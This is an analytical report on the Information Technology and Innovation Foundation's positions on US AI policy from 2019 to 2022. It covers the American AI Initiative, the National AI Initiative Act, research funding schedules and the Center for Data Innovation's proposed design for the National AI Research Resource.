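# ITIF on US AI policy, 2019–2022: from the American AI Initiative to the AI Bill of Rights

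## ITIF and its approach to AI policy

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a Washington technology policy think tank that wants the US government to fund and use AI more, and to regulate it lightly. Between 2019 and 2022 it responded to four federal measures: the American AI Initiative, a strategy President Trump launched by executive order; the National AI Initiative Act of 2020; a plan for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give researchers shared computing power and data; and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House document on protecting people from harmful automated systems. ITIF's positions on all four rest on a general view of what government should do about new technology, which its analysts had published by early February 2019, just before the American AI Initiative began.

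### The organization and its authors

Robert Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006. According to the Economic Development Administration's *Robert Atkinson*, he had previously been a vice president of the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to centrist Democrats. ITIF calls itself nonpartisan, and its website carries endorsements from senators of both parties. It openly holds that innovation is "almost always a force for good" and that growth is usually fastest when companies, including large ones, compete under few restrictions.

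Most of ITIF's work on AI in these years came from the Center for Data Innovation (the Center), which has staff in Washington, London and Brussels. The Center's *About the Center* describes it as part of ITIF. Daniel Castro directed it. He had audited computer security at the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, as the Wilson Center's *Daniel Castro* notes, before joining ITIF in 2007. He succeeded Atkinson as ITIF's president on 4 May 2026, according to ITIF (2026).

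Joshua New and Hodan Omaar wrote much of the rest. New's *Why the United States Needs a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) gave the Center's fullest account of what it wanted from the federal government. Omaar, a former technology-risk consultant with a degree in economics and mathematics, covered AI policy in health care, education and government, according to AcademyHealth.

### Who pays for ITIF

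ITIF publishes the names of its larger donors but not the amount each one gives. The 2026 version of *Our Supporters* lists about sixty that contributed more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Most are companies or trade associations, and several build AI or sell the chips it runs on: Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The list also includes telecom firms, drug makers, five foundations and one anonymous donor.

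The public record of ITIF's funding is less complete for 2019–2022. In Techdirt's *Yet Another Telecom-Backed Think Tank Insists U.S. Broadband Is Great, Actually* (2022), a critic of the telecom industry named AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Verizon and T-Mobile as backers. The Hewlett Foundation's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* records philanthropic funding as well, a two-year grant of $100,000 for general support awarded in November 2020.

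Critics say ITIF's funding explains its views. Gizmodo reported from tax filings that trade groups for the cable, wireless, technology and film industries had given money to ITIF. The gifts total about $828,000 for the tax years 2011 to 2014, and all four groups are on the 2026 list. Gizmodo added that ITIF had attacked municipal broadband, which the cable association also opposed. The Center's AI work drew the same charge in 2021, after the Center estimated that the European Union's proposed AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) advised readers to look up a think tank's board members before trusting its reports.

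An ITIF spokesperson told Gizmodo that no supporter provides more than a single-digit percentage of the budget, and that donors have no say in its analysis, much as a newspaper keeps its advertisers away from its reporters. Such small shares limit any one company's leverage, but the figure doesn't show how much technology companies contribute in total. Many small contributions from firms with similar interests could still make up most of the budget.

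ITIF's AI proposals give mixed evidence of its donors' influence. New wanted regulators not to treat holding large amounts of data as anticompetitive and wanted Congress to raise the research tax credit, both of which would suit large technology companies. But New also proposed awards for up to 1,000 academic researchers who agree to stay in universities for five years, which would make hiring harder for the same companies. Even where a proposal suits donors, they may have given to ITIF because it already agreed with them. Either way, ITIF's cost estimates and factual claims need checking against outside evidence, though readers can judge its arguments without knowing who paid for them.

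### The innovation principle and the precautionary approach

Castro and Michael McLaughlin, a colleague at the Center, defined the two ideas behind ITIF's thinking in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Under the precautionary principle, they wrote, those who propose a technology that may harm the public or the environment must show that it will not, and government restricts the technology until someone proves it safe. The innovation principle holds instead that the great majority of innovations benefit society and carry modest, reversible risks, so government should clear the way for them and add guardrails only where necessary.

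Castro and McLaughlin support government regulation when there is good reason to think that markets, lawsuits and existing law will not control a problem, and when the potential harm is also more than minor. They argue that any new rule should hinder innovation as little as possible and that penalties should fall on those who cause harm. For example, they consider it legitimate to regulate self-driving cars for safety but wrong to restrict them to save drivers' jobs.

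Castro and McLaughlin oppose three kinds of AI policy. The strictest bans a use of AI outright, as the American Civil Liberties Union wanted for police use of facial recognition, at least temporarily. The second requires permission before AI is used. For example, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board that could audit, monitor and license "major" algorithms. The mildest allows a use but attaches conditions that Castro and McLaughlin regard as costly and unnecessary.

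ITIF's best argument is that restrictions also harm people, in ways that are easy to overlook. It points to bans on genetically modified crops, which it says raised food prices, and to research suggesting that slow approval of these crops in some African countries led to thousands of deaths from malnutrition. Similarly, it argues, a government that gives up facial recognition loses a tool against sex trafficking and passport fraud.

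The weak point is the premise about risk. Castro and McLaughlin accept that precaution makes sense for nuclear power, because a mistake there could be catastrophic, so their argument depends heavily on whether AI belongs with nuclear power or with ordinary innovations. On the most extreme dangers, they offer little beyond two confident quotations. Max Versace, who ran a robotics company, compared the chance of a scientist building Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, to that of someone accidentally making a space station out of Legos. Pedro Domingos, an AI researcher, said the films' scenario had no chance of happening. Neither remark is an estimate of risk, and neither is relevant to less dramatic harms such as a biased hiring system.

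The report's advice on timing is also somewhat inconsistent. Its summary advises policymakers to wait and craft solutions for specific problems if they occur, but its full definition lets government act on potential harms that are more than minor. Someone who follows the definition could therefore support quite a few rules made in advance, even though the summary would rule out almost all such rules.

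Other critics call innovation versus regulation a false choice, according to Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*. Its example is the draft EU rules, which proposed to ban certain systems, including social scoring that leads to unfavorable treatment, and which the critics saw as compatible with innovation. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay on the free-market blog Technology Liberation Front, partly answers this criticism. It grants that many hybrids lie between the two poles, and treats the choice as one about the law's starting point. Even a mixed system needs some presumption for uses of AI that nobody has yet studied, and ITIF and its opponents do disagree about what that presumption should be.

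### Abdication, regulation and facilitation

The innovation principle concerns rules, and a group that wanted government to stay out of AI entirely could accept most of it. ITIF disagrees with such groups about public money and public effort, and New's 2018 report explains why. New sorted government approaches to AI into abdication, regulation and facilitation, adding that most countries use all three but rely mainly on one.

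Abdication means leaving AI to the market. Those who favor it think that markets fail only a little here and that governments fail more, for instance when established companies use regulation to keep out competitors. New thought this was the American approach up to 2018, and quoted a spokesman for the Senate Commerce Committee who said that "the horse has already left the barn" and that government intervention could hold the technology back. New agreed that regulation could do so. But support was another matter, because in New's view the market would underinvest in AI for four reasons:

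- **Public goods.** Skilled workers and basic research benefit everyone, including a company's rivals. A firm that spends years training a new employee may lose that person to a competitor, so firms train too little.
- **Uncertainty.** Possible users wait for others to try a new technology first. Economists call this the penguin effect, after hungry penguins who each hold back from the water in case a predator is there.
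- **Benefits to third parties.** Self-driving cars could cut deaths and congestion for everybody on the road, but their makers cannot charge everybody for it.
- **Collective action.** Companies would all gain if they pooled their data, yet each has a reason to keep its own.

These are standard arguments in economics, and they give a reason for public support that does not depend on fear of China. But New did not measure how large any of the four problems was for AI, and gave no figure to support the claim that no single company could expect to recoup the cost of developing self-driving cars from these wider benefits. The list shows that some public support could help, but it is harder to determine how much is needed and for what.

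New used "regulation" to mean an approach whose main aim is to constrain and shape AI. New objected that this approach does nothing about the four problems above, since its supporters assume that companies will develop AI well enough on their own. Supporters of abdication make the same assumption, which ITIF considered mistaken, and differ from supporters of regulation only over whether to restrain AI.

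ITIF prefers facilitation, which is active public support for developing and adopting AI. New conceded that governments can take this support too far, by backing the wrong firms or shutting out foreign competitors, and gave China as the main example. The report's ideal strategy draws on all three approaches. Private companies and markets play the decisive part, while government modernizes regulation in ways that leave room for innovation and pays for things the market undersupplies. New's recommendations ranged from research funding to worker training.

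Castro had called for a national strategy a year earlier, in a December 2017 statement that ITIF released on the day he testified to a Senate subcommittee. New made the same case in ITIF's *U.S. Must Adopt National AI Strategy, New Report Warns* (2018), saying that government "can't sit on the sidelines." ITIF has kept this position, and a 16 November 2026 post on its *Data Innovation* page urged Congress to combine "sensible safeguards" with investment in research, infrastructure and workforce development.

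### Do advocates of regulation ignore US leadership?

New made a stronger claim about people who favor regulation, writing that they are not concerned with whether the United States leads the world in AI, only with whether AI develops in what they believe to be the right way. New's evidence was one sentence from a report by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expressing the hope that business and government could work together on "an ethically aware system of regulation for AI."

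The sentence comes from William Galston's *Why the government must help shape the future of AI*, published by Brookings, and does not mention American leadership. Galston was writing about the ethics of facial recognition, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. He wanted police to obtain the equivalent of a search warrant before using facial recognition to identify a particular person. He also wanted public debate, rather than car makers alone, to settle how a self-driving car should choose between two accidents.

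Galston did consider rivals when he discussed weapons. He advised against deploying fully autonomous ones for now, but warned that the United States has adversaries, that "they get a vote," and that if they rush ahead, it may have no choice but to respond. He also thought it made no sense to forgo autonomous weapons that could protect American forces against an enemy's. New could fairly have said that Galston neglects *economic* competition, since the report has no plan for research funding or for helping companies adopt AI. But that subject was outside the report's scope, so its omission is poor evidence that Galston was indifferent to it.

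Another Brookings report, published by Darrell West and John Allen in April 2018, fits New's picture even less. West and Allen recommended that the federal government invest more in AI, citing an estimate that it spent only $1.1 billion on unclassified work, far less than China. They also wanted better access to data and more training for workers. The same list of recommendations included human oversight of AI systems, action on bias, and regulation of AI's broad objectives instead of specific algorithms. West and Allen shared ITIF's complaint that European data rules put European firms at a disadvantage. Their recommendations combined support for AI with regulation, much as New's did eight months later.

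Support for regulation also came from outside think tanks. Galston's case for facial recognition laws relied mainly on Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, a company now on ITIF's list of supporters. New's three approaches sort policies reasonably well, but they unfairly describe what at least some of ITIF's opponents cared about. Those opponents wanted American AI to succeed and disagreed about which rules it needed.

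### The four federal measures

The measures that ITIF responded to differ in legal force:

- **11 February 2019: the American AI Initiative.** President Trump launched it with Executive Order 13859. An executive order directs federal agencies, within the powers and budgets that Congress has given them. It cannot create new funding, and a later president can revoke it.
- **1 January 2021: the National AI Initiative Act of 2020.** This is a statute, which Congress passed as part of the annual defense bill. It binds the government until Congress changes it. A statute can authorize spending, but agencies usually still need a separate appropriation before they can spend the money.
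- **23 July 2021: the request for information on the NAIRR.** The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, and the National Science Foundation asked the public how to build the resource. A request for information collects comments and creates no duties or funding.
- **4 October 2022: the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.** OSTP published it as a white paper. It is non-binding: despite the name, it gives nobody a right to enforce in court, and it imposes no obligations on companies or agencies.

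## Federal money and coordination: the American AI Initiative and the National AI Initiative Act

In a 2018 report, New gave four reasons why markets would underinvest in AI and concluded that Congress and the White House should write and fund a national strategy. Over the next four years, the federal government did more to write a strategy than to fund it. President Trump's order of February 2019 made AI a priority for research agencies but gave them no money for it. The National AI Initiative Act then put federal coordination into law. By July 2022, ITIF wanted Congress to more than double spending on AI research in a single year.

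### What ITIF asked for in 2018

New set six goals for the strategy. The government should supply the data, skills and public research that AI depends on, use AI more itself (including in defense), help industry adopt it, defend the free flow of data across borders, keep regulation friendly to innovation, and help workers displaced by automation. New also made forty recommendations, only a few of which included numbers.

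New wanted Congress to give the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science, at least $200 million more each year for AI. In 2017, NSF funded $122 million of core AI research and turned down another $174 million in proposals that it rated competitive or highly competitive. The increase would have been more than enough to fund those proposals. New also wanted stipends for at least 1,000 doctoral students in computer science and an increase in one version of the research tax credit from 14 to 20 percent.

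New's evidence that other countries were pulling ahead was more mixed. France had promised €1.5 billion and South Korea about $2 billion, each over five years, while the US government had spent roughly $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015 alone. But New's complaint was about growth, and South Korea's plan was large for the size of its economy. China was the stronger example because it attracted 48 percent of global investment in AI startups in 2017, compared with 38 percent for the United States, although a single year of startup investment is weak evidence about the state of public research.

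### The executive order

Executive Order 13859, published in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), mostly assigns tasks and deadlines. Heads of agencies that fund research had to treat AI as a priority when drawing up budgets and report each year which programs the priority covered and how much they expected to spend. All agencies had to look for data and models they could open to outside researchers. Six, including NSF and the Department of Energy, had to favor AI when allocating time on their high-performance computers, as far as the law allowed.

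Other tasks went to the White House and the Commerce Department. The Office of Management and Budget had 180 days to produce guidance on regulating AI, which it finished in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also had 180 days to plan the government's role in setting technical standards. The national security adviser had 120 days to organize a plan, possibly classified, to protect the American advantage in AI from rival countries.

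The order applied "subject to the availability of appropriations" and set no spending target. Each agency head was to budget whatever amount was "appropriate."

Castro welcomed the initiative the same day in a statement from the Center for Data Innovation, saying it would help the United States keep pace with China. But he added that the administration would have to do more than "reprogram existing funds" to make the initiative transformative. He asked the administration to seek significant funding increases from Congress, regulate AI lightly, resist "roadblocks or speed bumps" such as export restrictions, adopt AI faster within government, and reform worker training.

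There is a reasonable case for starting with existing funds, since an order that waited for Congress to provide new money might have waited a long time. Agencies can change their priorities within a year, and their budget requests then give Congress specific proposals to fund. The order also required standard accounting, which led NITRD, the program that coordinates federal research on computing, to begin publishing a consolidated figure for AI research spending. Before that, no consistent series showed whether the government was spending more on AI.

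*U.S. AI Policy Report Card* (Omaar 2022) lends this case some support. It reports that non-defense spending on AI research rose from about $1 billion in fiscal 2020 to about $1.6 billion in fiscal 2021. Congress settled the 2021 budget days before the National AI Initiative Act became law. Some of the increase may reflect agencies learning to label their work as AI, but the order probably had some effect. Castro was nonetheless right to object that it could not deliver a large or lasting increase without Congress.

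### From bill to law

ITIF supported two attempts to get the money from Congress. The first was S. 1558, a 2019 Senate bill from Martin Heinrich and Rob Portman that would have provided $2.2 billion over five years. In *Statement of Support for the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act*, New called federal support for AI research up to that point "lackluster" and praised the bill for giving the government concrete steps to take.

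The second was H.R. 6216, which the Democratic chair of the House Science Committee, Eddie Bernice Johnson, and its senior Republican, Frank Lucas, introduced in March 2020. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI Legislation in 2020* valued it at nearly $6.5 billion over five years and called it Congress's most ambitious attempt so far to advance AI. ITIF and the Center both endorsed the bill in statements printed in the House Science Committee's *H.R. 6216, National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020). ITIF called it an important step toward keeping American technological leadership, and the Center said it could decide whether the United States stayed ahead of China or fell behind.

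The bill had a broad range of endorsers, including Amazon Web Services, IBM, Carnegie Mellon University and the Future of Life Institute, a group best known for its warnings about dangerous AI. One reason may be that the bill paired research with a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST would write. ITIF, though wary of regulation, did not object to the framework in its endorsement.

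The bill entered the annual defense act through an amendment that Representative Kendra Horn offered in the House Armed Services Committee, according to the House Science Committee (2020). The final version created several things:

- a National AI Initiative Office within OSTP, to coordinate federal work on AI research, education and infrastructure
- an advisory committee to the initiative
- a network of National AI Research Institutes, mostly led by NSF
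- a task force to plan the NAIRR, the proposed shared computing resource

OSTP opened the new office on 12 January 2021, less than two weeks after the Act became law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *National Defense Authorization Act Propels National Strategy on AI Development* (2021).

The Act's funding was less certain than its offices, because naming a program in a statute does not fix its budget. The American Institute of Physics' summary, *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*, describes the sums in the Act as "recommended funding levels." Funding for the research institutes, for example, fell from $118.5 million in fiscal 2023 to $69 million in fiscal 2024, according to NITRD, though part of the fall may come from the timing of multi-year awards.

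### The 2022 report card

In July 2022, the Center's Omaar graded nine areas of federal policy on a four-step scale, and none earned the top grade. "Failing" meant that policy was causing the country to fall behind its competitors, "approaching" meant that it helped only partially or inconsistently, "meeting" meant that it kept the country level with them, and "surpassing" meant that it properly supported American leadership.

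| Policy area | Grade | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Approaching | Federal spending and tax support are too low |
| Regional tech hubs | Meeting | Government could choose locations more rigorously |
| Workforce | Failing | AI education is uneven and immigration rules are outdated |
| Access to AI resources | Approaching | Public-sector researchers lack computing power |
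| Government adoption | Approaching | Policy neglects barriers in financing, purchasing and oversight |
| Technical standards | Meeting | The industry-led system works but needs more international effort |
| Regulation | Meeting | A light touch has worked, but recent moves depart from it |
| Intellectual property | Approaching | The rules for AI inventions are uncertain |
| Trade | Approaching | More data agreements and better-aimed export controls are needed |

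The failing grade is the best supported. Employers registered about 308,000 candidates for H-1B skilled-worker visas in fiscal 2022, when the annual cap was 85,000. For one common type of green card, the average wait for Indian nationals was 195 years. Omaar wanted Congress to abolish the per-country limits that cause such waits and to test a visa for AI entrepreneurs. Omaar also reported that only 51 percent of American high schools offered a basic computer science course.

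The grades are judgments, and some depend on ITIF's own view of good policy. Regulation earned "meeting" because the federal government had followed the innovation principle more closely than any other government. A reader who thinks AI needs firmer rules would give a lower grade on the same facts. The scale is also hard to reconcile with the country's actual position. Six of the nine grades fall below "level with competitors," yet Omaar described the United States as the world leader in designing AI chips, with at least 62 firms developing them against 29 in China.

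Omaar wrote that the new coordinating office's effectiveness "remains to be seen," but did criticize the level of research funding and asked for at least $4 billion in fiscal 2023. Omaar reported that funding had risen from about $1.6 billion to $1.7 billion, although the second figure was the Biden administration's request for fiscal 2022 rather than money Congress had approved.

The complaint also covered tax support for research. Starting in 2022, a provision of the 2017 tax law made companies spread their deductions for research costs over five years. Omaar estimated that this cut the effective subsidy for research from about 9 percent to 4 percent, and wanted Congress to raise the subsidy to at least 15.5 percent.

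### Export controls

The report card's trade chapter departs from what Castro said in 2019, when he listed export restrictions among the obstacles the administration should resist. None of New's 40 recommendations called for such restrictions either. Omaar, however, based the trade grade partly on the need for new export controls.

Omaar wanted narrow export controls. Omaar thought broad limits on general-purpose AI software would delay American products and help foreign competitors. Existing rules already covered many of the specialized programs and datasets with military uses. Omaar supported controls on equipment for making AI chips because the United States and its allies dominated that market, so buyers would have few other suppliers if those countries acted together. The proposal did not extend to finished chips, so American chip designers could have kept selling them abroad.

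ITIF therefore still objected to restricting AI in general but made an exception for one part of the supply chain. The exception rests on a practical test of whether the country imposing a control can deny the product to a rival. Castro's short statement had included no test and, taken literally, would have ruled out the controls that ITIF supported three years later.

### The doubling schedule

The $4 billion figure came from the National Security Commission on AI, an independent body that Congress set up in 2018. Omaar reported that the commission advised the government to double non-defense spending on AI research every year from a base of $1 billion in fiscal 2020, to reach $32 billion in fiscal 2026. That would put spending on AI research on a par with spending on biomedical research.

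The description doesn't quite match the total. Doubling $1 billion every year from 2020 to 2026 means six doublings, which give $64 billion. Five doublings give $32 billion, so the schedule works only if the first doubling falls in fiscal 2022, which is how Omaar applied it. The annual amounts are then $2 billion, $4 billion, $8 billion, $16 billion and $32 billion, or $62 billion over five years. That total is nearly ten times the value the Center had put on H.R. 6216 when it called the bill Congress's most ambitious attempt.

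Actual budgets developed very differently. The figures below for 2024 to 2026 come from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), with the Pentagon's share subtracted.

| Fiscal year | Commission's schedule | Non-defense AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2 billion | $1.7 billion (requested) |
| 2023 | $4 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.1 billion |
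| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.3 billion (estimated) |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.2 billion (requested) |

Congress came fairly close to the sum that Omaar requested for 2023. After that, federal spending fell far behind the commission's schedule, and by 2025 it was about a fifth of what the commission had wanted.

Even the early growth is smaller than it looks. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported $338 million of AI research for fiscal 2021 and about $1.27 billion for fiscal 2024, an increase that accounts for more than three-fifths of the total rise between those years. About $980 million of the 2024 figure went to programs that mainly concern something other than AI, such as managing large datasets. NIH may have done much more AI research by then, or it may have counted more of its existing work. Without NIH, non-defense AI spending grew by about 44 percent over the three years,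 far less than a doubling every year.

The 2026 figure also calls for caution because it is President Trump's request, not what agencies finally spent. NITRD notes that actual spending on high-priority research tends to exceed requests. Official counts also differ on whether the request raises or lowers NSF's AI funding. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that the administration wanted to cut NSF by $4.9 billion while keeping its AI and quantum research at current levels, and NSF shows its AI funding rising slightly, from $636 million in 2024 to $655 million in the 2026 request. NITRD's tables, which also count the AI portion of broader programs, show NSF's AI research falling from about $825 million to $517 million. None of these counts brings the total near the schedule. If 2026 spending matched the previous year's, it would be about a tenth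 of $32 billion.

### American leadership without the money

The United States kept its lead in AI anyway. SCSP (2024), a think tank that grew out of the commission, attributed this to companies such as OpenAI and Google, which could pay for their own research. American companies still had the strongest models in late 2026.

This counts against some of ITIF's predictions. New had written that without a suitable strategy, American AI firms "will lose their advantage in global markets," and the Center had presented H.R. 6216 as possibly decisive in the contest with China. ITIF can fairly reply that the country adopted much of a strategy, that federal research spending rose, and that Washington later restricted China's access to advanced chips. We can't know what would have happened without the Act. But the American lead clearly did not depend on $62 billion of public research, and private investment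 was a much stronger force than New expected in 2018.

ITIF's argument about basic research is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on who is ahead. Omaar repeated New's point that companies spend too little on research that also benefits their rivals, and added that they choose potentially profitable fields and neglect others that might serve the public. Large private budgets do not remove either problem, since a company can spend billions on training its next model and still have little reason to fund work that would help everyone equally.

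The size of the gap is unclear. Omaar cited a 2020 study by researchers at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania as showing that only 18 percent of the AI algorithms in use came from the private sector, and the rest from federally funded institutions. But the study's title refers to algorithms that "underpin computing in the modern enterprise," a much wider field than AI. The study also covers past research, and although public research may have produced most of the important ideas of past decades, we can't infer from that what an extra billion dollars would produce now.

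Omaar reports that universities produced the largest share of peer-reviewed AI papers in every major country, and that companies produced the second-largest share in the United States, at 19 percent. If academic researchers still do most of the open work, cutting their funding would probably reduce it, and companies would have limited reasons to replace it. The government appears to accept this division of labor. NITRD describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments," in the same document that sets out the reduced funding request for 2026.

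Universities also might not have been able to use so much money so quickly. New reported that 58 percent of new computer science PhDs took private-sector jobs in 2015, up from 38 percent ten years earlier, and that the median salary for a postdoctoral researcher in industry was twice that at a university. Omaar gave the workforce a failing grade for related reasons. When researchers are that scarce, part of a budget that doubles every year will go to paying the same people more. Higher pay would keep some of them in universities, as ITIF wanted, and its proposals for fellowships and visas would add others. But a doctorate takes about as long as the whole schedule of increases, so most of the new students would not have finished until the last and largest increase arrived.

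New's 2018 request avoided this difficulty because it rested on good proposals that NSF had already received but could not afford to fund, which showed that there were researchers to use the money. The $32 billion target came from a comparison with biomedical research, and Omaar did not give a similar count of AI projects waiting for funds.

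## A shared computing resource for researchers: ITIF's design for the NAIRR

ITIF had firmer evidence of unmet need when it asked for computing power. Training an AI system can take more computing power than a university can afford, so many academics apply for time on federally funded supercomputers. Omaar (2020), in *How the United States Can Increase Access to Supercomputing*, found that academics were requesting more than three times as much time as the machines could supply. Less than a month later, Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act, which required a plan for the NAIRR. In September 2021, the Center told the planners how it would build the NAIRR.

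### The shortage of computing time

Omaar's figure came from XSEDE, an NSF program that shared eight computer systems among researchers across the country. The Energy Department's program for its most powerful machines had a similar gap. After inflation, NSF's spending on high-performance computing fell by about half between 2010 and 2019, while the Energy Department's rose by about 90 percent. The Energy Department's largest machines suit a few enormous calculations, but most AI projects that used supercomputers needed only tens or hundreds of processors for computations they had to run many times. Omaar asked Congress for $10 billion over five years, with at least $500 million a year for NSF and $1.5 billion a year for the Energy Department.

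Researchers were short of computing time, but the size of the shortage for AI is uncertain. XSEDE served every science and did not record which projects used AI. Computer and information science received only 3 percent of the time XSEDE allocated in 2019, although some projects in biology, physics and other fields also used AI. Researchers did not pay for the time, so some may have asked for more than they needed. But most applicants already had peer-reviewed grants, so much of the unmet demand came from projects that other scientists had judged worth doing.

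### A corporation, local machines and a cloud

In the Center for Data Innovation's *RFI Response National AI Research Resource* (2021), Omaar and Castro proposed that Congress give the money to a new private non-profit corporation. Their model was the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed federal funds to local stations but ran none of them. The president would appoint the new corporation's board, and the Senate would confirm it.

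The corporation would own no computers but would pay for local systems at universities, colleges and research institutes, and for national resources that people could use online, such as a research cloud. The cloud would be a separate non-profit. Its public and private members would offer some of their computing time in return for access to government datasets. It could also buy services from commercial cloud companies, which would help it start quickly.

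Universities could run only their own machines instead of using the cloud, and some research requires such machines. Cloud computing works well when a task splits into many independent pieces. But the parts of a climate model constantly exchange data, so the model runs better on a machine with fast internal connections.

Omaar and Castro suggested choosing who would build the local systems through a reverse auction, in which bidders compete to offer the lowest price for building and maintaining a system. Universities, companies and local governments could bid together. The cheapest bidder may not provide the best service, and Omaar and Castro acknowledged that officials would need to examine the auction's terms carefully.

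Places with a lot of AI research but little compute would have priority. Utah, for example, had a world-renowned institute for scientific computing but no large academic supercomputer. South Dakota also lacked powerful machines, but it had none of the 161 universities that Omaar had identified as major research institutions. Omaar and Castro feared that a machine in such a place might produce little new research. They suggested that institutions there first spend more on AI research, show that they had sought industry partners, or show that the machine would help train underrepresented groups.

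This is a sensible way to avoid idle machines, but the Center's map of need was unreliable. It measured each state's access by how much XSEDE time its researchers used. Low use could mean that they had too little compute, had good machines on campus, or didn't need much. Omaar listed Indiana among the states short of compute, although Indiana University hosted part of XSEDE and had unveiled a new supercomputer suited to AI in January 2020. Omaar and Castro called the map limited and asked the task force planning the NAIRR to collect better data.

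### Innovation and competitiveness

Omaar and Castro wanted academics in any field to compete for computing time by submitting proposals. Companies would instead receive vouchers for computing time and expert help, and the value of each voucher would depend on how well the work fitted a national competitiveness strategy. Omaar and Castro also suggested a separate program for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions.

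The vouchers were based on a distinction between innovation and competitiveness. Innovation means developing a better product, production process or way of organizing work. Competitiveness is an economy's ability to succeed in world markets without subsidies or protection. Omaar and Castro compared a researcher who develops AI for construction with one who develops AI for manufacturing. Both are innovating, but only the manufacturing research would make the country more competitive, because American factories compete with foreign ones while builders mostly sell their work locally. A NAIRR aimed at innovation should support both researchers equally, while one aimed at competitiveness should favor manufacturing.

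The two goals can lead to different choices, but construction is a less clear example than it seems. A company that develops AI for construction can sell the software abroad, even though the buildings stay where they are. Cheaper construction also lowers the cost of a new factory. Officials would have to predict effects like these to set the value of each voucher, and New had warned in 2018 that governments can back the wrong firms. Omaar and Castro left the choice of industries to a future national strategy.

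Dakota Cary of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, gave the task force different advice. In *Recommendations for the National AI Research Resource Task Force*, Cary wanted the NAIRR to support research "irrespective of potential commercial implications" and to help developers the market serves poorly. That seems a better use of scarce computing time, since companies already have reasons to invest in their own, as Omaar and Castro themselves pointed out.

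### Dividing scarce time fairly

Omaar and Castro described two ways to pursue even a simple goal, such as giving compute to the greatest number of researchers. Officials could try to leave as few researchers as possible below some minimum amount of compute. Or they could start with whoever has the least, give that person as much as they need, and continue down the line until the compute runs out.

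To illustrate the difference, suppose four researchers each need 50 hours of computing time and already have 0, 10, 40 and 90 hours, and the NAIRR has 50 hours to share among them.

| Researcher | Hours at the start | Hours if as few as possible fall short | Hours if the worst-off come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| D | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Minimizing the number of people who fall short means giving 40 hours to B and 10 to C, which leaves only A short. Serving the worst-off first means giving all 50 hours to A, which leaves B and C short. The total shortage is 50 hours either way, so the choice only affects who falls short.

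Minimizing the number of researchers who fall short favors those who already have almost enough, often at richer universities, and someone with nothing might never get any computing time. Serving the worst-off first avoids that, but could use up the whole supply on a few people. Omaar and Castro didn't choose between the two, but advised the task force to consult experts in mechanism design, a branch of economics that studies which rules produce which outcomes. Their regional policy is somewhat at odds with simply serving the worst-off first, because places with little compute and little research would have to make a case before they got a machine.

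### Objections to building it at all

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research organizations that study the social effects of technology, asked the task force to recommend against shared infrastructure. Their main objection was that only large technology companies could supply enough compute in the near future. They argued that the NAIRR would therefore spend public money on the firms whose control over AI it was supposed to loosen, and that researchers would depend on those firms' tools. They quoted John Etchemendy, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which had campaigned for a national research cloud. Etchemendy had said that building a supercomputer center would be "a huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years.

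The two groups filed their comments two days after the Center, so Omaar and Castro were not replying to them. But the Center's design addressed part of the groups' objection, because it included locally owned machines and let universities avoid the cloud. The NAIRR pilot, which NSF opened in January 2024, also suggests that the groups underestimated public computing. Of the pilot's first 35 projects, 27 received time on NSF-funded systems and eight on the Energy Department's, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*.

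The worry about dependence is better supported. CDO Magazine reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI joined the pilot, and *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists credits and tokens for AI services among the resources available to researchers. The companies donate these resources rather than selling them to the government, but a researcher who learns to work on one company's system may well buy from that company later. The Center's design would have let the research cloud pay such companies, and Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Google's parent company are on ITIF's 2026 donor list.

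The AI Now Institute and Data & Society also objected to the energy that large AI systems use. They compared the technology industry's carbon footprint to that of aviation and attributed 45 percent of the industry's footprint to data centers. Omaar and Castro did not discuss energy in their comments. But these figures cover the whole industry, and most of its computing would happen even without a NAIRR. The extra energy would depend largely on how many researchers trained very large models, and Omaar and Castro wanted to give priority to the many with more modest needs.

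Another objection was that the NAIRR would help spread biased systems. The two groups pointed to language models trained on internet text that had produced discriminatory output, and they warned that companies could reuse academic models in products without public oversight. They wanted to spend the money on scholarships, research into AI's social effects and public consultation instead. Those may deserve funding, but researchers also need compute to test large models for bias. The pilot's first projects included work on language model safety and privacy-protecting synthetic data.

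Universities may also lack people more than machines. Cary wanted the NAIRR to focus on talent and data as well as compute. Omaar had made a related point in 2020: supercomputers need specialist staff, who can earn far more in industry. The Center therefore wanted researchers to be able to request these specialists' help along with computer time, as XSEDE already allowed. The excess demand at XSEDE shows that many qualified researchers did lack compute, but not whether spending the same money on salaries would have achieved more, because people who have left for industry don't apply for time on public machines.

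### Ethics rules for AI research

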